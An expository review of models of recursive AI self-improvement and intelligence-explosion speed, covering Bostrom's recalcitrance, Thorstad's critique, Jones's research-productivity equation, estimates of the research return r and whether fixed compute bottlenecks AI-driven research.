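Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could drop around the human level. One missing insight might delay human-level AI for years, and finding it could take a system from below human level to far above it. Or an AI might contain a general reasoning component that is slightly worse than its specialised ones. Improving that component would have no visible effect until it overtook the others, and then the whole system would improve quickly with no increase in effort.

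He also distinguishes the system's algorithms from its content and hardware. An AI that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read at machine speed could master the Library of Congress within weeks, even if nobody knew how to improve its algorithms. A project could also run the same software on more computers. Doubling the budget would let it run roughly twice as many copies in the short term, though the price of computers might rise if many projects did this.

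Each of these events, such as reading a library for the first time, happens only once. In the equation, it divides R by some number and speeds up improvement by the same factor, but it does not change q. If recalcitrance is otherwise constant and drops to a tenth, the doubling time also drops to a tenth, and growth is still exponential. For sustained acceleration, Bostrom needs improvements that keep making later ones easier, and his only quantitative argument for this is the comparison with Moore's law.

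If the first human-level AI is an emulation of a scanned brain, he expects recalcitrance to plummet and then rise again once programmers have removed the worst inefficiencies. He says the shape of the curve is not yet well known and a slow takeoff cannot be ruled out, although he thinks a fast or moderate one is more likely.

### The limits of prediction

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) accepts Bostrom's equation but challenges the assumption that recalcitrance stays low. Benthall shows that if optimisation power and recalcitrance both increase linearly with intelligence, intelligence eventually grows linearly over time, the case p − q = 0. Bostrom does mention that recalcitrance could rise, though Benthall says he does not. Bostrom explains that engineers often make the easiest improvements first, and compares the process to a jigsaw puzzle, which gets harder after the corners and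 edges are done and easier again near the end.

Benthall's more original argument is that an AI cannot become more intelligent in any field without getting better at predicting things in it, so if prediction is hard to improve, intelligence is too. He models the AI as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a prior (a probability for each hypothesis before it sees any data) and updates these probabilities as data come in. Such a system can get better at prediction in four ways, and he asks how much the AI could improve in each way without outside help.

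The system can calculate its updates more accurately only until they are perfect, and faster only until it reaches the limit of its hardware. Recalcitrance becomes infinite at either limit. The system cannot improve its prior by thinking, because the prior is by definition what it believes independently of the data. Better data would help without any fixed limit, but the system has to get that data from the world, and how hard that is depends on its surroundings. Benthall concludes that a self-improving AI would mainly need faster hardware and better data.

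The argument is strongest against an AI that improves only its own software, without new data or chips. Even then, the first two limits establish only that progress must eventually stop, not how recalcitrance changes before it does. A program far below the limit could still double its speed many times, and the doublings might be easy until the last few.

The claim about the prior assumes an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which has already considered every hypothesis and learned everything it can from its data. Real systems consider few hypotheses and use approximations, so a better learning algorithm can extract more from the same data. Designing such algorithms is a large part of AI research. Benthall says his arguments are not decisive against an intelligence explosion, but he identifies data and hardware as inputs whose cost could make q positive.

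### The burden of sustained growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that AI may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth assumptions. An explosion requires intelligence to grow by several orders of magnitude, so evidence that it is growing fast now is not enough. World population, for example, grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model projected that it would be infinite by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

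Unlike Chalmers, Thorstad denies that the proportionality thesis keeps holding over many generations. The example of Turing comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about later generations. Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of switching between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and the machines he designed may have had no design ability at all. Both criticisms are convincing. The example shows that a talented designer can produce something remarkable, which is a much weaker claim than that the ratio between a system's ability and its successor's is fixed.

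Thorstad's general reason for expecting the thesis to fail is that good ideas become harder to find as more of them are found. He thinks better researchers cannot remove this difficulty, because it is part of the problem itself. He adds that a process may depend on a part that nobody can speed up. For example, if a tenth of a program's running time cannot be reduced, the program can become at most ten times faster, however much the rest is sped up.

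An AI that does its own research may become more productive as the problem gets harder. Under constant recalcitrance, raising its ability from 1 to 2 takes one unit of effort, from 2 to 4 takes two, and from 4 to 8 takes four. Each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last, but a system with p = 1 also works twice as fast after each doubling, so growth is exponential. If the effort per doubling increases by less than a factor of 2 each time, growth is faster than exponential. Ideas can therefore become harder to find during an explosion, and Thorstad has to show that the difficulty increases faster than the researchers' ability.

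Thorstad makes this case most directly against Bostrom's use of Moore's law. Bostrom assumed that constant effort had produced constant doublings, though he acknowledged in a footnote that the resources going into chips had grown. Thorstad cites an economic study that found the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising and that the historical record, put into Bostrom's model, would not support even exponential growth.

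The eighteenfold drop does not establish this by itself. At one doubling every two years, the period contains about 21 doublings, so the effort per doubling increased by roughly 14 per cent each time, far below a factor of 2. If research ability were proportional to the number of transistors, these figures would still imply acceleration, though less than Bostrom's R = 1/I does.

Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his further claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If research ability follows the same pattern, each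 additional unit of it takes exponentially more computing power, and growth would slow at any fixed value of p. But these tasks don't measure the ability to design better AI, so they don't show whether that ability follows the same pattern.

### How long a finite run has to last

Chalmers's restriction to a finite number of generations answers part of this criticism. Physical limits are no objection if they lie beyond the level that counts as superintelligence. With gains of 10 per cent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations and a thousandfold increase 73, so the proportionality thesis does not have to hold indefinitely. *Rebooting the Singularity* similarly separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

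The restriction does not answer Thorstad's main objection, because he expects returns to diminish during the run. He argues that even a small decline becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles. Suppose again that the first gain is 10 per cent, but the elasticity of G′ with respect to G is slightly below 1. At 0.99, a hundredfold increase takes 66 generations instead of 49, and at 0.98 it takes 168. At 0.95, G never reaches a hundredfold increase, because it levels off at less than seven times its starting value.

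Larger steps leave more room for returns to diminish. If AI<sub>1</sub> were twice as capable as its creator, an elasticity of 0.85 would be just enough for a hundredfold increase. Returns can also diminish without imposing any ceiling. If recalcitrance rises as I<sup>0.1</sup>, the percentage gains shrink as intelligence increases, but so slowly that the total has no limit. For a sequence of 10 per cent steps with a constant elasticity, however, a difference of about two hundredths in the elasticity separates a hundredfold gain from a ceiling below it, and neither Turing's example nor the history of chips can be used to estimate the elasticity that precisely.

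## The feedback parameter in growth models

Economists who study innovation use an equation that splits this elasticity into two parts. One describes how much extra researchers add when they work in parallel, and the other describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from this equation, partly because past research provides data on how the two parts combine.

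### Jones's equation

Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would have a permanently higher growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this. The number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century, yet economic growth stayed roughly constant. In the notation that papers on AI now use, Jones's alternative is

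dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that scales their productivity.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. Two teams that test the same idea at the same time achieve less than twice as much as one, which economists call "stepping on toes". Doubling the staff doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6.

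The positive exponent β describes how ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate, δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>, which falls as A rises. If β is 0.5 and the staff stays the same, every doubling of technology reduces the growth rate by about 29 per cent.

With a fixed human workforce, each doubling takes 2<sup>β</sup> times as long as the one before. At β = 0.5, ten doublings take about 75 years if the first takes one year.

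Steady growth requires a growing workforce, because the growth rate stays constant only if L<sup>λ</sup> rises as fast as A<sup>β</sup>. Technology then grows at λ/β times the rate of the workforce, and this ratio is the research return, r. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, a workforce that grows by 5 per cent a year supports technological growth of about 6 per cent.

### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Let A be their algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling A halves the compute needed to run a system of a given capability, and let C be the compute available to run them. The amount of AI labour is then

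L = C·A

If a group of chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, it can run 2,000 of them once A has doubled. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup> = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

With C constant, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup> again, with p = 1 + λ − β. The proportional growth rate is δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>λ−β</sup>. Each doubling of A multiplies this rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2<sup>β</sup>, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. The rate rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. If λ equals β, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller than β, the rate falls.

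More chips would not change which of these cases applies. With λ = 0.6, doubling C only makes everything happen about 1.5 times as fast. The threshold doesn't depend on A either, so a system with constant λ and β does not cross it by becoming more capable. Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion using the ratio of the strength of feedback to the rate at which research gets harder. In that model, the transition to self-amplifying progress depends on the structure of the research loop and need not occur at any particular level of capability.

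Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise capability by one unit, whereas Jones's β describes how the effort needed to raise it by a given percentage changes as capability grows. Constant recalcitrance corresponds to β = 1. If β is 0.5, ideas are getting harder to find in Jones's sense even though recalcitrance is falling.

### Direction and speed

Each doubling of A takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 6.7 per cent less time than the last. If the first takes a year, the series 1 + 0.933 + 0.871 + … adds up to about 15, so A becomes infinite in the model after about 15 years. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last.

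The table compares these two cases with two others. The first doubling always takes one year.

| λ | β | r = λ/β | Exponent 1 + λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 6.7 per cent shorter | 7.5 years | after 15 years |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 3.4 per cent shorter | 8.6 years | after 29 years |
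| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | the same | 10 years | none |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.2 per cent longer | 13.9 years | none |

As with Bostrom's equation, the threshold determines whether growth accelerates or slows, but not how fast it is. The accelerating and slowing cases differ by less than a factor of 2 in the time they take to double ten times, a gain of about a thousandfold. The length of the first doubling matters much more. If it takes one month instead of a year in the last row, ten doublings take about 14 months. Although that system slows from the start, the accelerating system in the first row would need almost 14 years to catch up, and by then each would have doubled about 37 times.

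The value of r also does not determine how quickly the speed changes. The first two rows have the same r, but the singularity comes about twice as late in the second because both exponents are half as large. Halving λ (more duplicated work) and β (a slower rise in difficulty) leaves the ratio λ/β unchanged but halves the difference λ − β, which controls the doubling times.

### Different quantities called r

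In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which corresponds to λ/β. Ord uses the same letter for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both versions have their threshold at 1, because each exceeds 1 when λ > β, but their values generally differ. The case with r = 1.2 in Eth and Davidson's sense has r = 1.1 in Ord's.

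Confusing r with Ord's exponent can produce large errors. A reader who took an r of 1.2 for Ord's exponent would conclude that each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last and that the singularity comes after less than 8 years instead of 15. Converting between the two also requires β, since Ord's exponent equals 1 + β(r − 1).

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a third version of r. Its research input combines AI labour with a fixed amount of compute for experiments. It therefore multiplies λ by α, the weight of labour in that combination, and defines r as λα/β. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and α = 0.5, r is 0.6, so a process that would accelerate if labour were the only input slows down instead.

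Under the definition based on cumulative effort, the return also depends on how that effort grows. Suppose again that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. If a field keeps doubling its workforce at regular intervals, each doubling of cumulative effort eventually brings 1.2 doublings of technology. If the same number of people work for twice as long instead, there is no additional duplication, and each doubling of cumulative effort brings 1/β, or 2, doublings of technology in the long run. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore applies the definition along a "balanced path", where effort and technology both grow at constant rates. Past research may come close to such a path, but an intelligence explosion would depart from it. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring the return to research away from that path as future work.

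### Counting papers

Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with a toy model that needs no calculus. The model starts with one AGI (artificial general intelligence), their term for a system that can do all the work of AI research. It writes one paper a month. These papers reduce the computing power each AGI needs, so the same hardware can run more of them. Each new AGI also writes one paper a month, and none becomes more productive.

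The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers and therefore two months. After that, two AGIs share the work, then four, then eight. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling requires:

| Papers for successive doublings | Months for successive doublings | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 | slows down |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | exponential |
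| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.71 | infinite after 8 months |

In the first case, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, but there are only twice as many AGIs to write them. In the third case, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers, so it takes three quarters as long as the one before. The doubling times form the series 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + …, which adds up to 8.

The value of r in the last row follows from the total number of papers. If four papers already existed at the start, the total rises to 6, 9 and 13.5, increasing by half with each doubling of efficiency. Doubling the total therefore yields about 1.7 doublings of efficiency.

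In this model λ is 1, because each AGI writes one paper a month however many others there are. Eth and Davidson also leave out duplicated work when they translate r into dates. They assume the first doubling after full automation takes one month. If r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37 per cent less time than the last, and the fifth takes less than five days. Duplicated work would moderate both the slowdown and the acceleration. With λ = 0.6, each doubling would take about 20 per cent longer than the last if r is 0.7, and about 24 per cent less time if r is 3.

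Growth is exactly exponential only if r is exactly 1, which looks unlikely to happen by chance. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might still keep progress close to exponential by imposing restrictions when it seems too fast and lifting them when it seems too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

Eth and Davidson assume in their model that every doubling of cumulative research brings the same number of doublings in efficiency. They defend this by assuming that each idea improves software by a certain percentage while new ideas take steadily more work to find. They also cite experience curves, which show production costs falling by a constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles, as they have for decades with transistors and solar panels. But experience curves are based on units produced, not research, and workers may become more efficient through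 practice without any formal research. Eth and Davidson concede that if their model's main assumption is wrong, it could overturn their analysis.

### More researchers or better ones

Good's argument was about machines that design more intelligent machines. In the toy model, AGIs become more numerous but never more intelligent, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that it ignores improvements in capability. Ord objects that a later economic model by Davidson and others also leaves out such improvements, because progress in it consists of rising efficiency. He calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion", and concludes that no one has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion.

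Ord nevertheless considers such a model "something of a lower bound". AI systems could also do research on becoming more intelligent, and the best strategy would presumably combine both kinds of research. A project that can choose between them should do at least as well as one limited to the first. Eth and Davidson likewise think new capabilities have contributed much more to AI's usefulness than lower running costs have. For example, OpenAI followed GPT-3.5 with both a cheaper version of similar quality and the more capable GPT-4. Eth and Davidson observe that developers usually get more excited about more capable models than about cheaper ones.

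This argument holds only if the rest of the model is right, including the assumption that more copies always amount to more research. Tadepalli points out that Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Setting λ below 1 only increases the number of students required. If some problems are beyond a system's ability, running more copies of it may never solve them.

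Tadepalli replaces the single quantity of labour with a range of research tasks, some of which only people can do. If AI can do nine tenths of the work and all tasks must be done in fixed proportions, people can concentrate on the remaining tenth, which limits the gain to tenfold, as in Thorstad's example of the computer program. Beyond that point, making AI cheaper to run adds nothing. Progress then follows Jones's equation with a fixed workforce and slows down, even if r, calculated from efficiency alone, is well above 1. If more work on other tasks can partly make up for the tasks only people can do, the limit is higher but remains.

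To avoid this slowdown, AI must keep taking over the remaining human tasks. Automation is also not enough on its own, because a fixed number of chips would have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers, which supplies the growing workforce that Jones's equation needs for sustained growth. Self-sustaining acceleration in this model requires automation and efficiency to both improve fast enough, and whichever has the lower return sets the limit.

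The toy model is therefore not a lower bound while research still depends on people. But the model starts from full automation, which removes this limit and makes Ord's argument much stronger. Even then, his argument concerns the speed of research under the model's other assumptions and doesn't establish how intelligent the resulting systems would be.

Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson try to include intelligence by converting it into labour. If an improvement in capability raises the output of AI researchers as much as running twice as many copies would, they count it as one doubling of software. Davidson and Houlden do the same. The conversion lets r cover both kinds of progress, but it assumes that every gain in ability is worth some finite number of extra copies. Tadepalli's example of the students casts doubt on that assumption, though his own model makes it within each task, where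 an AI that does the job brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a lower cost. Davidson and Houlden describe their conversion as speculative and also calculate r from running efficiency alone. This gives a lower value, though they still think it is fairly likely to exceed 1.

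## Estimates from past research, and the part played by compute

No AI system yet does all of its own research, so nobody has measured the research return r for such a system. The available estimates are based on research done by people. Economists estimate r by dividing a technology's rate of improvement by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If a program's efficiency doubles ten times while its research staff doubles five times, r is 2. The calculation is exact when both grow at constant rates. Applying the result to AI also requires assuming that AI labour can replace human labour, and that nothing else that grew over the same period contributed to the gains.

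### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared growth with research effort in several industries and in the US economy as a whole. They define research productivity as the annual growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. For the whole economy, they estimate that number by dividing spending on research and similar work by the earnings of college graduates. Research productivity fell almost everywhere they looked:

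| Field | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Computer chips, since the early 1970s | −6.8 per cent a year |
| Seed yields | about −5 per cent a year |
| Treatment of cancer and heart disease | similar to seed yields |
| Individual firms | about −10 per cent a year on average |
| US economy, since the 1930s | −5.1 per cent a year |

The eighteenfold fall in chip research productivity that Thorstad cites comes from this study. Across the whole economy, research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold.

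These declines show that ideas got harder to find, but they are not enough to determine whether r is above 1. Chip density grew at a steady 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year, so research effort must have grown by about 6.8 per cent a year. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5. In the US economy, research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year. If the economy's productivity grew by 1 to 2 per cent a year, r was only about 0.2 to 0.5. The value of r was therefore far above the threshold for chips and far below it for the economy, even though research productivity fell at similar rates in both.

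Eth and Davidson give comparable figures for hardware. Over the long run, the cost of computing halved about seven times each time cumulative research spending doubled. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, the cost halved about five times per doubling. They say these figures may be somewhat too high.

Alston and Pardey (2022) point out in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that Bloom and colleagues' finding depends on defining ideas so that a constant flow of them produces exponential growth. Plant breeders who add a tenth of a tonne per hectare to yields every year are becoming less productive by that definition, because their percentage gains shrink. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. That is the right question for a feedback loop, because the threshold depends on proportional growth.

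### Estimates for software

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) apply Jones's equation to software. They call dividing the growth rates the "naive method" and consider it suitable for rough estimates, though it can mislead when λ is small. The equation has three unknowns (λ, β and a scaling constant), so estimating them requires knowing the level of technology on at least four dates, even with perfect data.

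Real data are also noisy. The efficiency of the chess program Stockfish rose gradually for years, then jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. Such a jump can distort the estimates from a statistical model that allows only small fluctuations. Erdil and colleagues find that two very similar assumptions about the noise lead to substantially different values of λ, β and r. They suggest using Bayesian methods when data are scarce, because these start from a range of plausible values and quantify the remaining uncertainty.

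Eth and Davidson list the central estimates from this work:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 |

They consider computer vision the most relevant of these to advanced AI. The estimate for it runs from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th, which includes both fading and explosive progress. Suppose AI takes over the research, the first doubling takes a month and no work is duplicated. Ten doublings would then take about 25 months at the low end of the range, 5 months at the central estimate and 3 months at the high end.

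The number of AI researchers a group of chips can run depends on the compute needed to use a trained system. The figure for vision instead measures the compute needed to train a system, and the figure for reinforcement learning measures how much data a system needs.

The percentiles also leave out errors in choosing what to measure. For chess, one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. If efficiency and the smaller group both double every two years, while the larger group doubles every six, r is 1 using the smaller group and 3 using the larger one. Erdil and colleagues warn that such differences are largest in new fields, where a narrow group starts small and can grow very fast.

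The output is no easier to measure, because efficiency has to be inferred from other data. Two published estimates of China's productivity growth between 1978 and 2004 differ widely, at 3.6 per cent a year and near zero, largely because they use different GDP figures. For AI, researchers either track the compute needed to reach a fixed score on one test or fit a model that averages progress over many systems. Erdil and colleagues find neither approach completely satisfactory.

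They also propose that any measure of research effort should at least explain progress better than the assumption that effort has no effect. Often no available measure meets this standard. Research presumably matters, so these failures suggest that the data are too poor to show how much.

### Adjusting the figures for AI

Eth and Davidson add a rough estimate for algorithms in general. On problems with large datasets, the median class of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year. That gives an r of 4, though they consider the assumptions questionable. Close to half the classes hardly improved, so a slightly different selection of algorithms could have given an r near zero.

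They then raise their estimate of r by up to a factor of 2 because developers also improve a model after its main training. Developers train it further on selected examples, build scaffolds around it and find ways to run it faster, and these gains multiply those from better training algorithms. Figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues help to check the size of this adjustment. One estimate is that the efficiency of pretraining, the long first phase of training, triples every year. For the whole process of building a model, Parker Whitfill and others estimated a factor of 3.5 a year in 2025, and Anson Ho estimated 10 in 2026. If research effort is the same in each case, replacing 3 with 3.5 raises r by 14 per cent, and replacing it with 10 raises r by 110 per cent, so r could double or barely change. An estimate that includes the gains from scaffolds must also count the work of the people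 who built them.

Eth and Davidson next adjust, perhaps by another factor of 2, for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. Some of this may count the same gain twice, because a laboratory can use a doubling of training efficiency to build the same model with half the compute or a better model with the same compute, but not both. The adjustment should include only improvements beyond what the efficiency gain already provides.

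A better model may be worth more than a cheaper one. On the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, 1 per cent more training efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability is worth 0.15 to 0.3 per cent more copies of the model. Together, these imply that 1 per cent more training efficiency is worth about 1 to 2 per cent more copies. This allows an adjustment of up to 2, but the estimate of 0.15 to 0.3 per cent is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks. It also assumes that enough copies can make up for lower ability, which Tadepalli doubts.

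With both adjustments, Eth and Davidson's best guess is about 1 to 4. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2 because a software-only explosion would have to proceed without new chips. This last step matters most because it moves part of the range below the threshold.

### When staff and compute grow together

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, and their supply of it has grown very fast. We therefore overestimate r if we attribute all past progress to growth in staff. Suppose that in one year a field's staff doubles while its compute and software efficiency both quadruple. If we measure against staff alone, r is 2.

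If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and labour for one third, effort has doubled 1.67 times and r is 1.2. If AI takes over the research and compute stops growing, only the labour third can still increase, so the effective return is 0.4. The same history supports a value of 2, 1.2 or 0.4, depending on how one treats compute.

Cunningham and colleagues include compute in the weighted index of effort behind their September 2026 estimate. They assume that algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute each tripled every year, so r is 1. The statistical uncertainty is again large. According to Eth and Davidson, the 95 per cent interval for the doubling time of language model efficiency is 5 to 14 months. This alone would put r anywhere between about 0.5 and 1.5. With Ho's tenfold annual growth in efficiency, r would be 2.1.

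Effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, since they had no figures for how much laboratories spend on running AI systems to do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If such use is now a substantial part of research effort, the current r is lower, unless algorithmic progress has sped up to match.

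Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's weight in research effort stays at one third, an r of 1 falls to 0.33 once compute is fixed. Eth and Davidson halve r, which corresponds to a weight of one half. With a weight of one third, their range would be about 0.3 to 1.3.

These calculations assume that labour keeps the same weight however plentiful it becomes. Whether it does depends on how easily one input can replace another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this as the percentage by which a buyer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. A delivery company needs one driver per van, so it won't buy extra vans when they get cheaper, and σ is close to 0. A factory that can burn either gas or oil will switch to whichever is cheaper, so σ is high.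 Economists call two inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. At exactly 1, each input's share of spending stays the same when prices change.

The next table shows how research effort changes if AI labour grows while compute stays fixed. The two inputs start with equal weight, and effort starts at 1.

| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
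| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

At σ = 0.5, no amount of labour can raise research effort beyond twice its starting level. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the general rule. If σ is above 1, fixed compute does not prevent an explosion, and r only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's weight has to exceed 1, as in the calculations above. If σ is below 1, explosive growth requires a negative β, meaning that each percentage gain makes the next one easier. But then a fixed human staff could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

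### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each, they compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips. If companies respond to cheaper compute by buying much more of it per employee, σ is high.

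In this version σ is 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. But as leading models get bigger, a useful experiment may also need more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its leading model. This number depends on research compute divided by the compute used to train that model. The estimate of σ then drops to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

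The same history can produce both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company with a constant staff uses 100 times as much of it, both for research and for training its leading model. A tenfold fall in price has led to a hundredfold rise in compute per employee, so σ is 2. But an experiment at the new scale needs 100 times the compute, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company still runs the same number of experiments per employee despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

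Random error does not explain the disagreement. Whitfill and Wu report two standard errors for each estimate. Even with the larger one, the 95 per cent interval is entirely above 1 in the first version and entirely below 1 in the second.

The data are weakest where the two versions differ. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Because the method relies on changes over time, assuming the wrong ratio doesn't affect the results as long as the true ratio stayed constant, but both results could be wrong if it changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second result is especially vulnerable, since they in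 effect assumed that the number of large experiments never changed.

They also observe that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the result. That argument has little force here because they derived research compute from training compute, so the two move together. Once the calculation includes training compute, mostly changes in headcount are left to explain. The first version has better data, but it leaves out the possibility that larger models require larger experiments, which is the main reason to expect a bottleneck.

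### Ways around the bottleneck

Eth and Davidson reply to the compute objection in several ways. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also run small experiments and extrapolate from them. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers might design experiments more carefully, catch faults before a run starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also concentrate on prompts and scaffolds, which need little compute to test.

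If the first reply is right, the bottleneck disappears. If every doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles both inputs to research, the number of AI researchers and the number of useful experiments, then research effort also doubles, whatever the value of σ. The reply fails if useful experiments must be near the size of the leading model. A laboratory that uses better algorithms to train a more capable model then needs equally advanced experiments, and it can run no more of them than before.

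If a laboratory can learn as much by extrapolating from runs a thousandth of the size, it can do 1,000 times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant factor of this kind does not change the conditions for an explosion. In the row with σ = 0.5, it would raise the ceiling on research effort a thousandfold without removing it. Human researchers already extrapolate too, so only an improvement on their methods would be new. To avoid a ceiling altogether, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

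Eth and Davidson accept that these workarounds could slow progress and consider the question open. They also point out that estimates from past data may be too optimistic, because growing compute let researchers look for new algorithms at scales nobody had tried, where easy discoveries were still available. With fixed hardware, no new scales would open up, and returns might diminish faster.

### What experiments could measure

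Past data are hard to interpret because staff, compute and model size all grew together. An experiment could vary them separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, so they propose two cheaper options. Laboratories could use AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

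The table of effort levels suggests that it would be hard to distinguish complements from substitutes with the survey. With twice the labour and the same compute, effort rises by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if σ is 2. Few managers could judge their own productivity that precisely. With 100 times the labour and the same compute, effort is multiplied by about 2 if σ is 0.5 and by about 30 if σ is 2, which would be hard to confuse. A laboratory can't hire 100 times as many people for a trial, but it could give a team 100 times as much AI labour, and that experiment would be much more informative.

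Researchers could also test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still help in large ones. If they usually do, a fixed supply of chips is less of an obstacle.

Another useful experiment would train old and new designs on both old and new datasets, to separate the gains from better algorithms from the gains from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If he is right, estimates of r depend partly on how long developers can keep finding or producing better data. Only a few companies have enough compute to run such tests at the scale of leading models. Even good measurements would not show that Jones's equation still holds when research labour grows a thousandfold within a few years.

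### Algorithms that need large training runs

So far, A has stood for a single level of algorithmic efficiency for models of every size. Work by Hans Gundlach and others in 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, suggests that no such single level exists. Gundlach's team found that pretraining efficiency improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the scale of leading models but only 1.5 a year at small scale. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about 98-fold and 8-fold. If research effort tripled every year, r would be 0.83 at the large scale and 0.37 at the small one.

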